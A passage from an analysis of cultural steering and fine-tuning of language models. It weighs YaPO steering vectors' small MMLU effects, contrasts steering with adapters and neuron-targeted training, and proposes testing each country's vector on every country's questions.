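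Bounhar and colleagues checked for side effects by testing the steered 2B model on MMLU. It scored 57.58% unsteered and between 56.97% and 57.37% with YaPO's vectors, which they describe as no measurable degradation. However, YaPO probably lowers MMLU performance slightly, because all 36 of its published scores, which leave out the three Portuguese-speaking countries, were below the baseline, while BiPO's were on both sides of it. They did not test arithmetic, which declined most when Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on cultural examples.

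### From interventions to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could lower a model's MMLU score even if steering on the same data leaves it nearly unchanged. YaPO trains about 65,000 numbers at a single layer, while even a small adapter usually changes many layers. Fine-tuning also changes whichever weights reduce the loss, whether or not they belong to the neurons that masking identifies. After survey training, most of the neurons that had been among the most active were no longer in that group.

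A developer could confine training to one country's neurons by updating only the weights attached to them. The masking results suggest that this would limit spillover without preventing it, since some of the changes made for Mexico would still affect how the model handles Spain. It might not help the target country either, since Hsieh and Lian tried a similar method with language neurons and it did no better than training random ones.

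A steering vector adds nearly the same thing to every input, so a model steered towards Japan would lean towards Japan even when someone asks about Kenya. An adapter's effect depends on its input, so it can learn when to have little effect, although Bielik's shift in answers about God shows that it may not. A steering vector would need something like the router in CultureManager to control when it is applied.

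The published results for YaPO cover each vector only on its own country's questions, so they can't show whether a country's own vector helps it more than another country's. Testing every vector on every country's questions would show, for example, whether the Egyptian vector helps Egypt more than the Moroccan or the Nepali one does. The 15 vectors already exist, and learning one for the 2B model takes ten minutes on eight processors.
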